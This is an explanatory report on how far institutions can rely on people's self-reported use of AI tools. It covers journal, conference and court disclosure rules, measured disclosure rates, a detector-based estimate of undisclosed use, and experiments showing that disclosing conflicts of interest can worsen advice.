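# Self-Reported AI Use: How Far Institutions Can Rely on Disclosure

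## What AI-use disclosure is and what institutions expect from it

An AI-use disclosure is a person's own statement of whether, how and why they used an AI tool in their work. Researchers submit these statements to journals and conferences, lawyers to judges, and students to the people who mark their essays. The practice spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It extends an older habit in academic publishing, where authors already disclose their funding and financial interests. Editors and judges use the statements to decide what to trust, whom to hold responsible and whom to punish, though they usually have only the person's word.

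The JAMA Network, which publishes the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its sister journals, has one of the more exact rules, which its editors revised in August 2026. Authors who used AI to prepare a manuscript, translate it or search the literature must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, state the dates of use, and describe how and where they used it. They must also confirm that they take full responsibility for the result. *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), an article on the rheumatology news site RheumNow, summarizes these requirements. In a note below the article, its author discloses only having "used AI to research and organize this content" and promises to answer for any errors.

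RheumNow is not a JAMA journal, so its author broke no rule, but readers of that sentence learn only that AI had some part in the article and who is responsible for mistakes. The author named no tool, version or date. "Research" could mean that a chatbot found JAMA's guidance or that it read and summarized it, and "organize" could mean that it ordered the bullet points or wrote them. Readers also can't tell whether the author checked the result against JAMA's text. A statement that met JAMA's rule would answer most of these questions, but readers couldn't tell from the statement itself whether it was true.

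### Mandates, attestations and checks

A disclosure mandate is an institution's rule that people must disclose their AI use. An attestation is a signed or ticked statement that a person followed a rule, and it can be a denial of AI use. For example, the program chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, ended the post announcing their 2026 policy by attesting that they wrote it without any large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Readers have no way to confirm this.

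Verification means that someone other than the person who made a statement checks whether it is true. The checker can look at the text alone or at a process record, which is evidence of how the work was made, such as a document's version history or saved prompts. A third-party record is one that someone other than the discloser keeps, such as an AI company's log of an account. Institutions also check the work itself, which can expose errors without showing who or what wrote it. For example, a judge who looks up every case in a brief may find that two do not exist.

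An AI-text detector is software that estimates from a text alone whether AI wrote it. Its sensitivity is the share of cases of AI use that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of cases without AI use that it flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and that an editor runs it on 1,000 papers whose authors disclosed nothing. If 200 of those authors used AI, the detector catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 16 of the other 800. If only 20 used AI, it catches 18 and wrongly flags about 20 others, so more than half of the flagged authors did not use AI. An editor therefore needs some idea of how common AI use is before giving a flag much weight.

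### The main rules

Journals were the first institutions to act on AI use. By early 2023 at least four papers had listed ChatGPT as a co-author, according to *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), a guide from Editage, a company that edits manuscripts. On 13 February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, published a position that most later rules follow. COPE (2023) held that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It requires authors who use one for writing, images or data to state in the Methods section which tool they used and how, and it holds them fully responsible for the whole paper, including the parts the tool produced.

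The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also moved to mandatory disclosure in 2023 (by May, according to Editage). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* now advises journals to require authors to describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the manuscript. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI to its recommendations, and the principles there, in ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, apply the disclosure duty to reviewers and editors as well.

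JAMA's August 2026 revision of its AI guidance newly bans authors from using AI to generate or format references, draft opinion articles or letters, or answer reviewers. Its editors had seen a rise in citations to papers that do not exist and a surge of opinion pieces and letters from authors without expertise in the topic. Authors may use AI to check grammar without disclosing it. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the editors' "foundational tenet" that authors answer for the accuracy of everything they submit. An author who discloses AI help with a letter to the editor is therefore admitting a violation, whereas disclosing the same help with a literature search meets a requirement.

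PLOS, a nonprofit publisher of open-access journals, requires authors to identify the AI tools they used, explain how they validated the output and specify which parts of the article it affected, according to the April 2026 summary in Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*. The validation requirement is unusual, since most journals ask only for a general acceptance of responsibility. In December, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) presented a further update on behalf of the journal's staff editors, intended to make AI use and disclosure clearer to authors, reviewers and readers.

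In 2026, ICLR's chairs required authors to disclose any use of an LLM in both the paper and the submission form, and required reviewers to disclose their use too. Failure to disclose can lead to desk rejection, meaning the organisers reject a paper without review.

In the United States, individual judges write many of the disclosure rules. Chief Judge Scott Palk of the Western District of Oklahoma requires anyone who used generative AI on a filing to name the tool and certify that they checked the accuracy of what it drafted, including citations (Palk, in *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*). A judge in Jacksonville requires every filer to certify either that generative AI played no part in the drafting or that a human personally reviewed whatever it drafted (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Gonzalez (2026), a federal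 judge in western Texas, also requires lawyers to certify that their use of AI exposed no confidential or privileged information. Some judges go further. Yeary (2026), in a survey of the orders for a drug and device law blog, described one in the Western District of North Carolina that requires filers to certify that they used no AI in their research, except AI within traditional legal research tools.

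Universities have no common rule on disclosing AI use. Many ask students to declare it on a cover sheet or in a note with the assignment, and many let the department or teacher set the limits on use, so a student can face different rules in two courses in the same term. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites research in which unclear classroom norms made students more anxious about whether to declare.

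| Regime | Who discloses, and where | What they must state | Sanction | What anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE (current text) | Authors, in the cover letter and manuscript | How they used AI | Corrective action; possibly a misconduct finding | The rule provides no check |
| JAMA Network (August 2026) | Authors, mostly in the Acknowledgment section | Tool, version, maker, dates, use, acceptance of responsibility | Rejection or correction after publication | Editors can ask for the original images |
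| PLOS (2026) | Authors, in Methods or Acknowledgments | Tools, validation, parts affected | Publication-ethics procedures, up to retraction | Concerns that people report |
| ICLR (2026) | Authors and reviewers, in the paper, form or review | Any use of an LLM | Desk rejection | Detectors pick out papers; human chairs look for evidence |
| Palk (federal court) | Lawyers and people representing themselves, in the filing | AI use, the tool, a check for accuracy | Sanctions under the federal rules on court filings | Judge and opponents can look up the citations |
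| University coursework | Students, to the marker | Varies by course | Usually the academic-misconduct procedure | Varies; often the marker's judgement |

JAMA's sanction in the table comes from Manusights, a company that reviews manuscripts, which described the rule as it stood before August.

Rules also differ in who must make a statement. Most require one only from people who used AI, so silence can mean either that an author used none or that the author did not report it. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* by requiring an explicit statement in every published manuscript. The two-certificate order in Jacksonville has the same effect. Making the statement takes a non-user a minute, while a user who wants to hide AI use has to lie in writing instead of leaving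 a blank.

### When silence counts as misconduct

ICMJE warns that nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", without naming the circumstances. COPE went further in 2025, when it revised its guidelines on retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published article. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the guidelines recommend retraction for "any form of misrepresentation" and list "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)" as an example alongside fraud and identity theft. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the main reason for the revision was systematic problems such as paper mills, businesses that sell fake articles. That explains why undisclosed AI is listed with fraud. Read literally, though, the clause also covers a genuine study whose author had a chatbot rewrite the introduction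 and forgot to mention it.

Two things narrow it in practice. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* treats questionable practices as "not equivalent" and leaves each case to individual assessment. COPE also sets a standard of proof. According to the summary in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, an editor needs clear evidence to retract. If the concern is credible but the evidence inconclusive, the editor publishes an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem. Clear evidence that an author used AI is hard to get. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) describes a COPE forum that year where discussion turned to editors' uncertainty about how to handle suspected but undisclosed use. ICLR's chairs faced the same difficulty in 2025. They promised to reject papers with extensive undisclosed use, but said in ICLR's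 follow-up post that they would act on a detector's flag only where a human chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references.

### How little the rules settle

Most disclosure mandates don't make clear which uses of AI an author must report. In the opinion paper *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, the Japanese obstetrician Matsubara (2026) observes that many journals require disclosure when authors use AI to "create, review, revise, or edit" but not when they use it to check grammar and spelling. An author who asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph and gets back smoother sentences has used it for both editing and grammar checking.

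Institutions that require disclosure of only some AI uses differ on which ones. JAMA and ICLR both require authors to disclose AI translation. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, written for the 2027 conference, replaced the blanket rule of 2026 with a long list of tasks. The *Journal of Science Communication* counts translation as routine editing that needs no disclosure, and its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* policy then instructs authors to write: "No AI-based tools have been used in preparing this manuscript". An author who follows that instruction after translating a paper with AI makes a false statement. JAMA also requires authors to disclose AI drafting, while ICLR only recommends disclosure for drafting parts of a paper and requires it for work closer to the science, such as proposing hypotheses, helping with proofs and interpreting results. ICLR also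 recommends disclosing the use of AI to format a reference list, which JAMA forbids.

Courts have similar trouble with the term "AI." UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) found that many orders conflate AI in general with generative AI, the kind that writes text. A lawyer might wonder whether a broadly worded order covers an ordinary search engine.

How much detail to disclose is just as unsettled. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) asks authors at the *American Journal of Political Science* to report the specific tasks they used AI for, both in the manuscript and in a questionnaire, but few editors are so explicit. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* examined 29 journals that orthopaedic surgeons use and that have AI policies, and found that 28 required disclosure. Eleven directed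 authors to the Methods section and four to a separate section, while the rest wanted a cover letter or several places, or gave no location. Ahmetoglu and colleagues reviewed publishers' policies and found little guidance on how to word a statement or how much to include. Authors who disclose usually name a tool and accept responsibility, though RheumNow's author named no tool. When the researchers gave 31 academics a form with questions about each kind of use, the resulting statements were on average 127 characters longer than those written without it and met more criteria for completeness. So part of the vagueness comes from giving authors a blank box. A common format may come from the publishers' association STM, which announced a joint effort with COPE and others in *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*. The first consultation closed in February 2026.

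### Five purposes for one statement

Institutions use the same few lines for five different purposes, and a statement can serve one of them well and another badly.

Institutions want disclosure to inform the reader. Jackson and colleagues wrote that there should be no "penalty" for using AI and that they simply want to understand how authors used it. The Federal Court of Canada's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) limits the declaration to this purpose. Parties state in a document's first paragraph that it contains AI-generated content, so that the court and the other side can "govern themselves accordingly". Readers can act on a disclosure only if it is specific. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, a post for the medical publisher JMIR, asks authors to report what the tool did and who verified the results,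 so that reviewers can spend their limited time where it matters.

Disclosure needs much less detail when its purpose is to assign responsibility. Lawyers in Miami-Dade County who use generative AI must certify that they verified every factual assertion and citation and that they accept "full responsibility for the contents of this filing" (quoted in Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*). The certificate adds little liability, because a lawyer who signs a brief is already responsible for it, but it removes the excuse that the signer did not know. COPE similarly holds authors responsible whether or not they disclose AI use.

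The Miami-Dade order also aims to discourage bad use of AI, above all invented citations. *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, in which county judge Benjamin explains the order to local lawyers, stresses that courts are not prohibiting AI. The hope is that lawyers who must certify that they have done a check will actually do it, but the text of the rule doesn't show whether they do.

Disclosure rules let an editor punish an author even when the work contains no visible error, because the omission or false statement is itself the offence. The threat of sanctions falls most heavily on authors who cannot tell what the rule permits. The *European Journal of International Law* accepts an article only if the human author's intellectual contribution clearly outweighs the AI's, so an author who discloses AI use candidly gives the journal evidence for rejecting the article. In *Generating the New World*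 (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Akira Kato objected that nobody can apply this test objectively, and warned that an unclear threshold, a duty to disclose and severe sanctions together could hold back legitimate changes in scholarly work.

Finally, some institutions want to measure how common AI use is. ICLR's organisers told authors for the 2027 conference that their disclosures could give the community useful information about how AI is changing research, and encouraged them to add as much detail as they liked. Authors write these disclosures in the paper itself, where the reviewers who will score it can read them. The count is less accurate if people leave things out, especially if the heaviest users leave out the most. The difference between how many people used AI and how many said so is the disclosure gap.

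## How much AI use is disclosed

Reported rates of AI-use disclosure in journals, conferences and preprint archives range from one paper in a thousand to almost two in three. Researchers looked in different parts of the paper, in different years and in fields with different habits, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more honest authors. To measure the disclosure gap, researchers also have to estimate actual AI use.

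### Journals

The largest study found the lowest disclosure rate. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) checked 5,114 highly cited journals for AI policies in January 2025. About 70% had one, and nearly all of those policies required authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards for statements that AI had helped with the writing, and found them in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

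He and Bu also estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers, mostly from the abstracts, and found that it grew at the same pace in journals with and without an AI policy. Most of the policies allow AI help with writing if the author discloses it, so the amount of AI text could grow at the same pace even if everyone complied, although the paper's title treats the result as a failure of the policies. Two thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is close to the share of all journals that have one. If the papers in the sample were spread across journals in about the same proportion, authors under a mandate were no more likely to disclose than authors without one. This evidence is thin because 76 papers are few and He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some authors may have submitted before there was a rule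 to follow.

He and Bu counted only disclosures in the Methods and Acknowledgments sections. They may have missed statements placed just before the references, which was the second most common location, after Methods, in the journal instructions they sorted. Other journals collect the statement in a cover letter or submission form, which readers never see. The 0.1% is therefore a low estimate of how many authors disclosed AI use to readers or journals.

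Two medical publishers have counted how often authors disclose AI use to editors. In 2023, the JAMA Network began asking every author, on submission, whether they had used AI to create or edit the manuscript. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in 2,257 (2.7%) of the 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of the network's journals between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. In a longer count, up to October 2025, the rate was 3.3% across more than 105,000 manuscripts, according to MedPage Today (2026). At the BMJ Group, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found disclosures in 1,431 (5.7%) of 25,114 submissions to 49 journals between April and November 2024.

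More than nine in ten of these authors reported no AI use, even though they were asked about it directly. Perlis, who edits JAMA's AI channel, told MedPage Today that he thinks AI use is "absolutely underreported" and that journals have to trust authors.

In one journal, the disclosure rate depended heavily on where researchers looked. For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* from January 2022 to March 2025 for the names of language models. Fifteen articles, or 0.2%, disclosed that a model had helped to write or edit the text. Perlis and colleagues found that 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to the same journal declared AI use on the submission forms. Differences between the studies explain part of the gap. About half of the period that Wolfrath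 and colleagues covered came before JAMA's rule, and they left out authors who had used AI only for code or figures. Only half of the declared uses across the JAMA Network were for language and editing. Even after doubling the acknowledgment rate to allow for the dates and halving the form rate to allow for the types of use, the rate on the forms is still about five times as high. Some declarations may never have reached the printed acknowledgments, or editors may have accepted fewer of the manuscripts that carried them.

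### Conferences and preprints

Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, collected the statements in papers from ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the statements and sort them by task. On a sample of 100 papers, it found the same statements as human readers, and its sorting by task scored about 91% against theirs. Disclosures appeared in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR (12,577 of 19,525) and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP (1,290 of 3,216). Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mention using AI to edit the paper, so almost all of them admit some use.

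ICLR encouraged authors to disclose AI use in a separate section, while EMNLP let them mention it in the main text or a submission checklist. A separate section probably increases disclosure, since authors who see the heading in other papers will notice that their own lacks it. But comparing the two conferences can't isolate that effect, because they differ in other ways. Only the ICLR figure includes rejected and withdrawn papers. ICLR's chairs also threatened to reject papers without review for undisclosed AI use. And the Association for Computational Linguistics, EMNLP's parent organization, bases the duty to disclose on how new the generated text or ideas are, so an EMNLP author who used AI only to polish the English may not have had to disclose it.

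Disclosure has risen fastest in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses AI models to read the full text of mathematics preprints (papers posted online, usually before journal review) that mention AI (*AI adoption and use*). The share of preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026). By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

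For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a mathematician at Ghent University, checked by hand all 152 new papers in classical analysis and representation theory that appeared on the preprint server arXiv from 14 to 18 September 2026. Authors disclosed some AI use in 61 of them (40%). In 53 they reported using it for the mathematics itself, and in the other 8 only for language, typesetting or figures. In 6 more papers the authors stated that they had used no AI, and the remaining 85 contained no statement.

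De Bie then wrote to every paper's authors, about 300 people, which the other counters had not done. He asked them to describe their AI use or to state that there had been none. He thanked those who already had a statement and sometimes suggested improvements. By the time he wrote up the exercise, he had 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised the paper, and some refused on principle to name the model they had used. De Bie doesn't report how many of the 85 papers without a statement involved AI, so the exercise can't measure how much AI use went undisclosed. It does show that some authors are willing to add a statement when a colleague asks, but that most don't reply to a polite personal email.

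| Count | Papers | Period | Share disclosing AI use | Where the disclosure appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 journal papers | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% (writing only) | Methods, Acknowledgments |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% (writing only) | Acknowledgments |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions to JAMA Network | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% | Answers at submission |
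| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group | April to November 2024 | 5.7% | Answers at submission |
| Abrishami | Mathematics preprints | August 2026 | 25% | Full text |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% | Main text or checklist |
| De Bie | 152 mathematics preprints | One week in September 2026 | 40% | Full text |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 conference | 64% | Mostly a separate section |

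### Why the counts differ

Part of the spread in disclosure rates comes from the dates of the counts. He and Bu's count stops in early 2025, about a year and a half before the mathematics figures. The rate in mathematics rose sixfold in four months, so a count from April 2026 would have put it close to the rate in medicine. More mathematicians may have started using AI in those months, or those who already used it may have become more willing to disclose it. Counts of disclosure alone can't separate the two.

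Disclosure rates in medicine and computer science differed widely even within the same year. In May 2025, authors declared AI use in 4.2% of submissions to JAMA's journals. Later that year, authors declared it in 64% of submissions to ICLR. Both institutions asked openly about AI use, and both could reject a paper over it. Computer scientists may well use AI more than clinicians do, but probably not fifteen times as much. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey in which researchers in quantitative and experimental fields were more open than others both to using AI and to disclosing it. An author risks little by disclosing AI use in a field where many papers do so, whereas a doctor who discloses it to a medical journal is one of the few.

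Preprints in biology fall between the two. Epoch AI's second count, Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (2026), found that 17% of them acknowledged using a large language model, about as many as acknowledged specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists have long credited such tools as part of their methods, and some may treat chatbots the same way.

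Formal rules explain disclosure rates less well than one might expect. Medical journals have some of the strictest mandates but some of the lowest rates. Mathematicians disclosed at a high rate even though some of their journals still had no binding rule. Springer told the editorial board on which De Bie serves that it would make AI statements obligatory for new submissions only by the end of 2026.

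### What the statements contain

Most disclosures report help with language. Among the BMJ authors who disclosed AI use, 87% said they had used it to improve their writing. At JAMA, language and editing accounted for half of the reported reasons, data analysis and statistics for 12%, and drafting for 8%. In the conference papers that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined, 96.5% of ICLR disclosures and 81.4% of EMNLP disclosures mentioned editing the paper. Writing or editing code came next, at 16.1% and 23.3%.

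The disclosed uses are mostly the ones that readers care least about. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Creating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Yet only about 2% of the disclosures at either conference mentioned synthetic data. Researchers may rarely have used AI for that purpose, or they may have used it and mentioned only the polishing. Mohapatra and Pruthi favour the first explanation, at least in part, since polishing text seems more acceptable and is probably more common, but the disclosures alone can't show which is right. The raters were volunteers, who probably cared about disclosure more than most.

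The mathematicians' statements look quite different. Of the 61 papers in De Bie's sample that disclosed AI use, 53 reported using it for the mathematics. Some name the model and the theorem it helped with, and De Bie recommends that others do the same. Measuring AI use by counting disclosures can therefore group together completely different uses, such as a cardiologist's and a mathematician's.

Statements also usually leave out what readers most expect, which is for authors to accept responsibility for the work. In the survey, 71% of the computer scientists wanted this, but only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures included it. About half of the ICLR statements listed tasks done without AI, the detail respondents considered least necessary. Fewer than half of the respondents wanted to know which model authors had used, although JAMA requires authors to name it.

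Some of the fullest disclosures may be the least informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors state that a language model refined the wording but had no part in the ideas, methods or analysis, and they take full responsibility for the content. The papers had no authors in common. An AI-text detector flagged the passage as machine-written, but a chatbot would rarely produce the same three paragraphs 95 times, so the authors more likely copied them from a template or from each other.

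The copied statement may describe many of the 95 papers accurately, since polishing is the most common use of AI. Authors also reuse standard wording for funding and ethics approval. But these authors did not write the statement about their own work, and a reader can't tell which of them checked that it was accurate. The 95 papers are under 1% of ICLR's disclosures. Mohapatra and Pruthi looked for exact duplicates, so that number excludes papers whose authors changed a few words.

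Authors who declare AI use also tend to understate its extent, according to the *Open Journal of Astrophysics* editor who blogs as telescoper (2026), writing from his own experience in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* This is one editor's impression, but if he is right, counting disclosure statements will not reveal how much AI use goes unreported even among authors who disclose.

### Estimating the gap

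The simplest way to learn how many people used AI is to ask them when nothing is at stake. AlFayyad and colleagues compared their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their work, and concluded that authors may be underreporting. But the surveys asked about research in general. A scientist who uses a chatbot every week may have written a particular paper without one, so the gap between use and disclosure at BMJ is smaller than the difference between those figures. Gonsalves (2024) found a similar pattern earlier among students at King's Business School in London, where 74% did not declare their AI use although the school required it.

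The alternative is to examine the papers. AI-text detectors make mistakes on individual papers, but if one knows roughly how often they err, one can correct the total. Let p be the share of papers whose authors used AI, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The share of all papers that it flags, q, is made up of its correct flags and its false ones:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

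Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Wolfrath and colleagues supply most of the numbers the formula needs. They ran the 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open* through a commercial detector, Originality.AI, to find those with more than 10% AI-generated text. It flagged 195, so q is 2.7%. The 15 articles that disclosed AI help with the writing give an estimate of the sensitivity, s. The detector flagged 6 of them, so s is 0.4. Articles published before ChatGPT became popular give an estimate of the false positive rate, f. The detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of these a month. Suppose f is 0.5%.

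The formula then gives p = (0.0269 − 0.005) / (0.4 − 0.005), or about 5.5%, which is roughly 400 articles. The detector would catch 160 of them and wrongly flag about 35 others, which accounts for the 195 flags. Fifteen of the 400 authors, just under 4%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing.

The sensitivity estimate is the weak point because it rests on only fifteen articles. The detector's true sensitivity on such papers could be anywhere from about 16% to 68% (95% confidence interval). Wolfrath and colleagues declined to calibrate the detector on these articles because there were so few. The assumed false-positive rate also matters because the flagged share is so small. The table shows how the result changes with both rates.

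| Sensitivity (s) | False-positive rate (f) | Articles with AI use | Share that disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.5% | about 1,020 | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0% | about 490 | 3.1% |
| 40% | 0.5% | about 400 | 3.7% |
| 68% | 0.5% | about 235 | 6.4% |
| 40% | 2% | about 130 | 11% |

In every row, at least 89% of the authors who used AI for writing did not say so in the acknowledgments. The exact gap between use and disclosure is uncertain, but it would be much smaller only if the error rate had stayed near that of the worst month before ChatGPT for the whole period.

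The 15 authors who disclosed may have used AI differently from those who did not, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix this. If the non-disclosers let AI write whole sections, the detector catches them more easily than it catches the disclosers, and the real number of users is lower than 400. If they mostly used it to fix grammar, the detector misses more of them and the real number is higher. Some of these light users may not have had to disclose, since JAMA's current rule exempts grammar checks, so the formula's estimate of the gap between use and disclosure may include people who broke no rule.

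Pooling more than three years of articles also hides the trend. The detector flagged no articles in January 2022 and 11.3% in March 2025. With the same assumptions, the formula gives an estimate of about 27% for AI use in March 2025.

Other estimates for the same period are of similar size. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector over submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts but only 10% of methods sections, so the result depends heavily on which part of a paper is tested. The detector had wrongly flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) from before ChatGPT, so false positives can account for very little of the 23%. Since no detector catches everything, the real share was probably higher. The abstract of their paper doesn't give the number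 of submitting authors who disclosed AI use, so it can't be used to calculate the gap between use and disclosure.

He and Bu did calculate such a ratio for the first quarter of 2025. They divided their estimate of AI content by the disclosure rate and got about 40 to 1, which they read as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI. The ratio implies AI content of about 17%. It rests on a statistical estimate for the whole group of papers, and He and Bu warn that their method can't distinguish light polishing from substantial drafting. Their count of disclosures may also be too low, for the reason given earlier, so 40 to 1 probably overstates how often authors fail to disclose. Even with four times as many disclosures, only one paper in ten with signs of AI would have carried a statement.

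More recent estimates of use are much higher. A 2026 preprint on astronomy, which telescoper discusses, estimated use without a detector by comparing how often certain words and phrases appear in papers with how often they would have appeared if language models did not exist. The second frequency cannot be observed after November 2022, so it has to come from a model of how scientific vocabulary would have changed anyway, and the estimate depends on that model's accuracy. The preprint concluded that more than half of recent astronomy papers were written with help from a language model, and that only a tiny fraction declared it. In biomedicine, Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reported a figure far above earlier estimates for papers from the previous December.

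If the biomedical figure is even roughly right, almost every medical author now uses AI, so readers learn very little from a bare statement that an author used it. They would learn more from a detailed account of how the author used AI, which disclosures seldom include, or from a credible statement that the author used none.

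## How disclosing a conflict of interest changes advice

People who know they will have to disclose something may do the work itself differently. The best evidence comes from conflicts of interest, in which professional duty clashes with private gain, as when a doctor recommends a drug whose maker pays her. In experiments since 2005, advisers who had to disclose a conflict often gave worse advice than advisers whose conflict stayed hidden. Regulators and professional bodies have long relied on disclosure to protect patients and clients, expecting them to treat advice with more caution once they know about the conflict.

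### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the original experiment, which involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, one per round, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator.

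Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of a jar's true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest. They earned $1 if the estimator guessed at least 50 cents too high, rising to $5.50 if the guess was more than $5 too high. In half of the conflicted groups, estimators got no warning. In the other half, large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion told estimators that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed. Advisers also wrote down their private estimate of each jar's value and earned a bonus for accuracy, so the experimenters could compare what advisers believed with what they advised.

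Cain's doctoral dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, contains the full results. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per round | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
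| Distance between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates, while those with a disclosed conflict went $7.10 above. Estimators who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less, and their guesses were about $2.50 further from it. But the advice they received was $4 higher, so their guesses were still higher than those of estimators who weren't told. When the conflict was disclosed, estimators also earned less and advisers earned more.

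The statistical evidence is strong for the increase in exaggeration but weaker for the changes in earnings. The estimators' loss has a p-value of 0.052, so a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty if disclosure made no difference. The p-value for the advisers' gain is 0.07.

The experiment also had a design flaw. People tend to undervalue jars of coins, so inflated advice often pushed estimators towards the truth. Estimators who read the warning guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly right, but they lost money because their individual guesses were further from the true value in both directions. Cain and colleagues recalculated the earnings using the unconflicted advisers' estimate of each jar's value. The estimators' loss and the advisers' gain are then both statistically significant, but this calculation replaces the real value with a common misjudgement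 of it.

A second experiment avoided this problem. Cain and his co-authors asked 261 people about four houses near the university, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Estimators had a photo, a map and a description of each house. Advisers also had its tax valuation and the prices of comparable homes. Each adviser advised the same estimator on all four houses. Advisers copied out the disclosure by hand so that estimators would notice it.

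Advisers whose conflict was not disclosed suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates, compared with about $52,000 for those whose conflict was disclosed. Estimators discounted the suggestions by about $11,000 without disclosure and about $26,000 with it, and this time the difference was significant. The larger discount did not offset the higher suggestions, and estimators' average earnings per house fell from $1.37 to $0.87, also a significant difference. Estimators with unconflicted advisers earned $1.86. In both experiments, everyone learned the true values in the later rounds, but this did not help the estimators.

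### Why disclosure backfires

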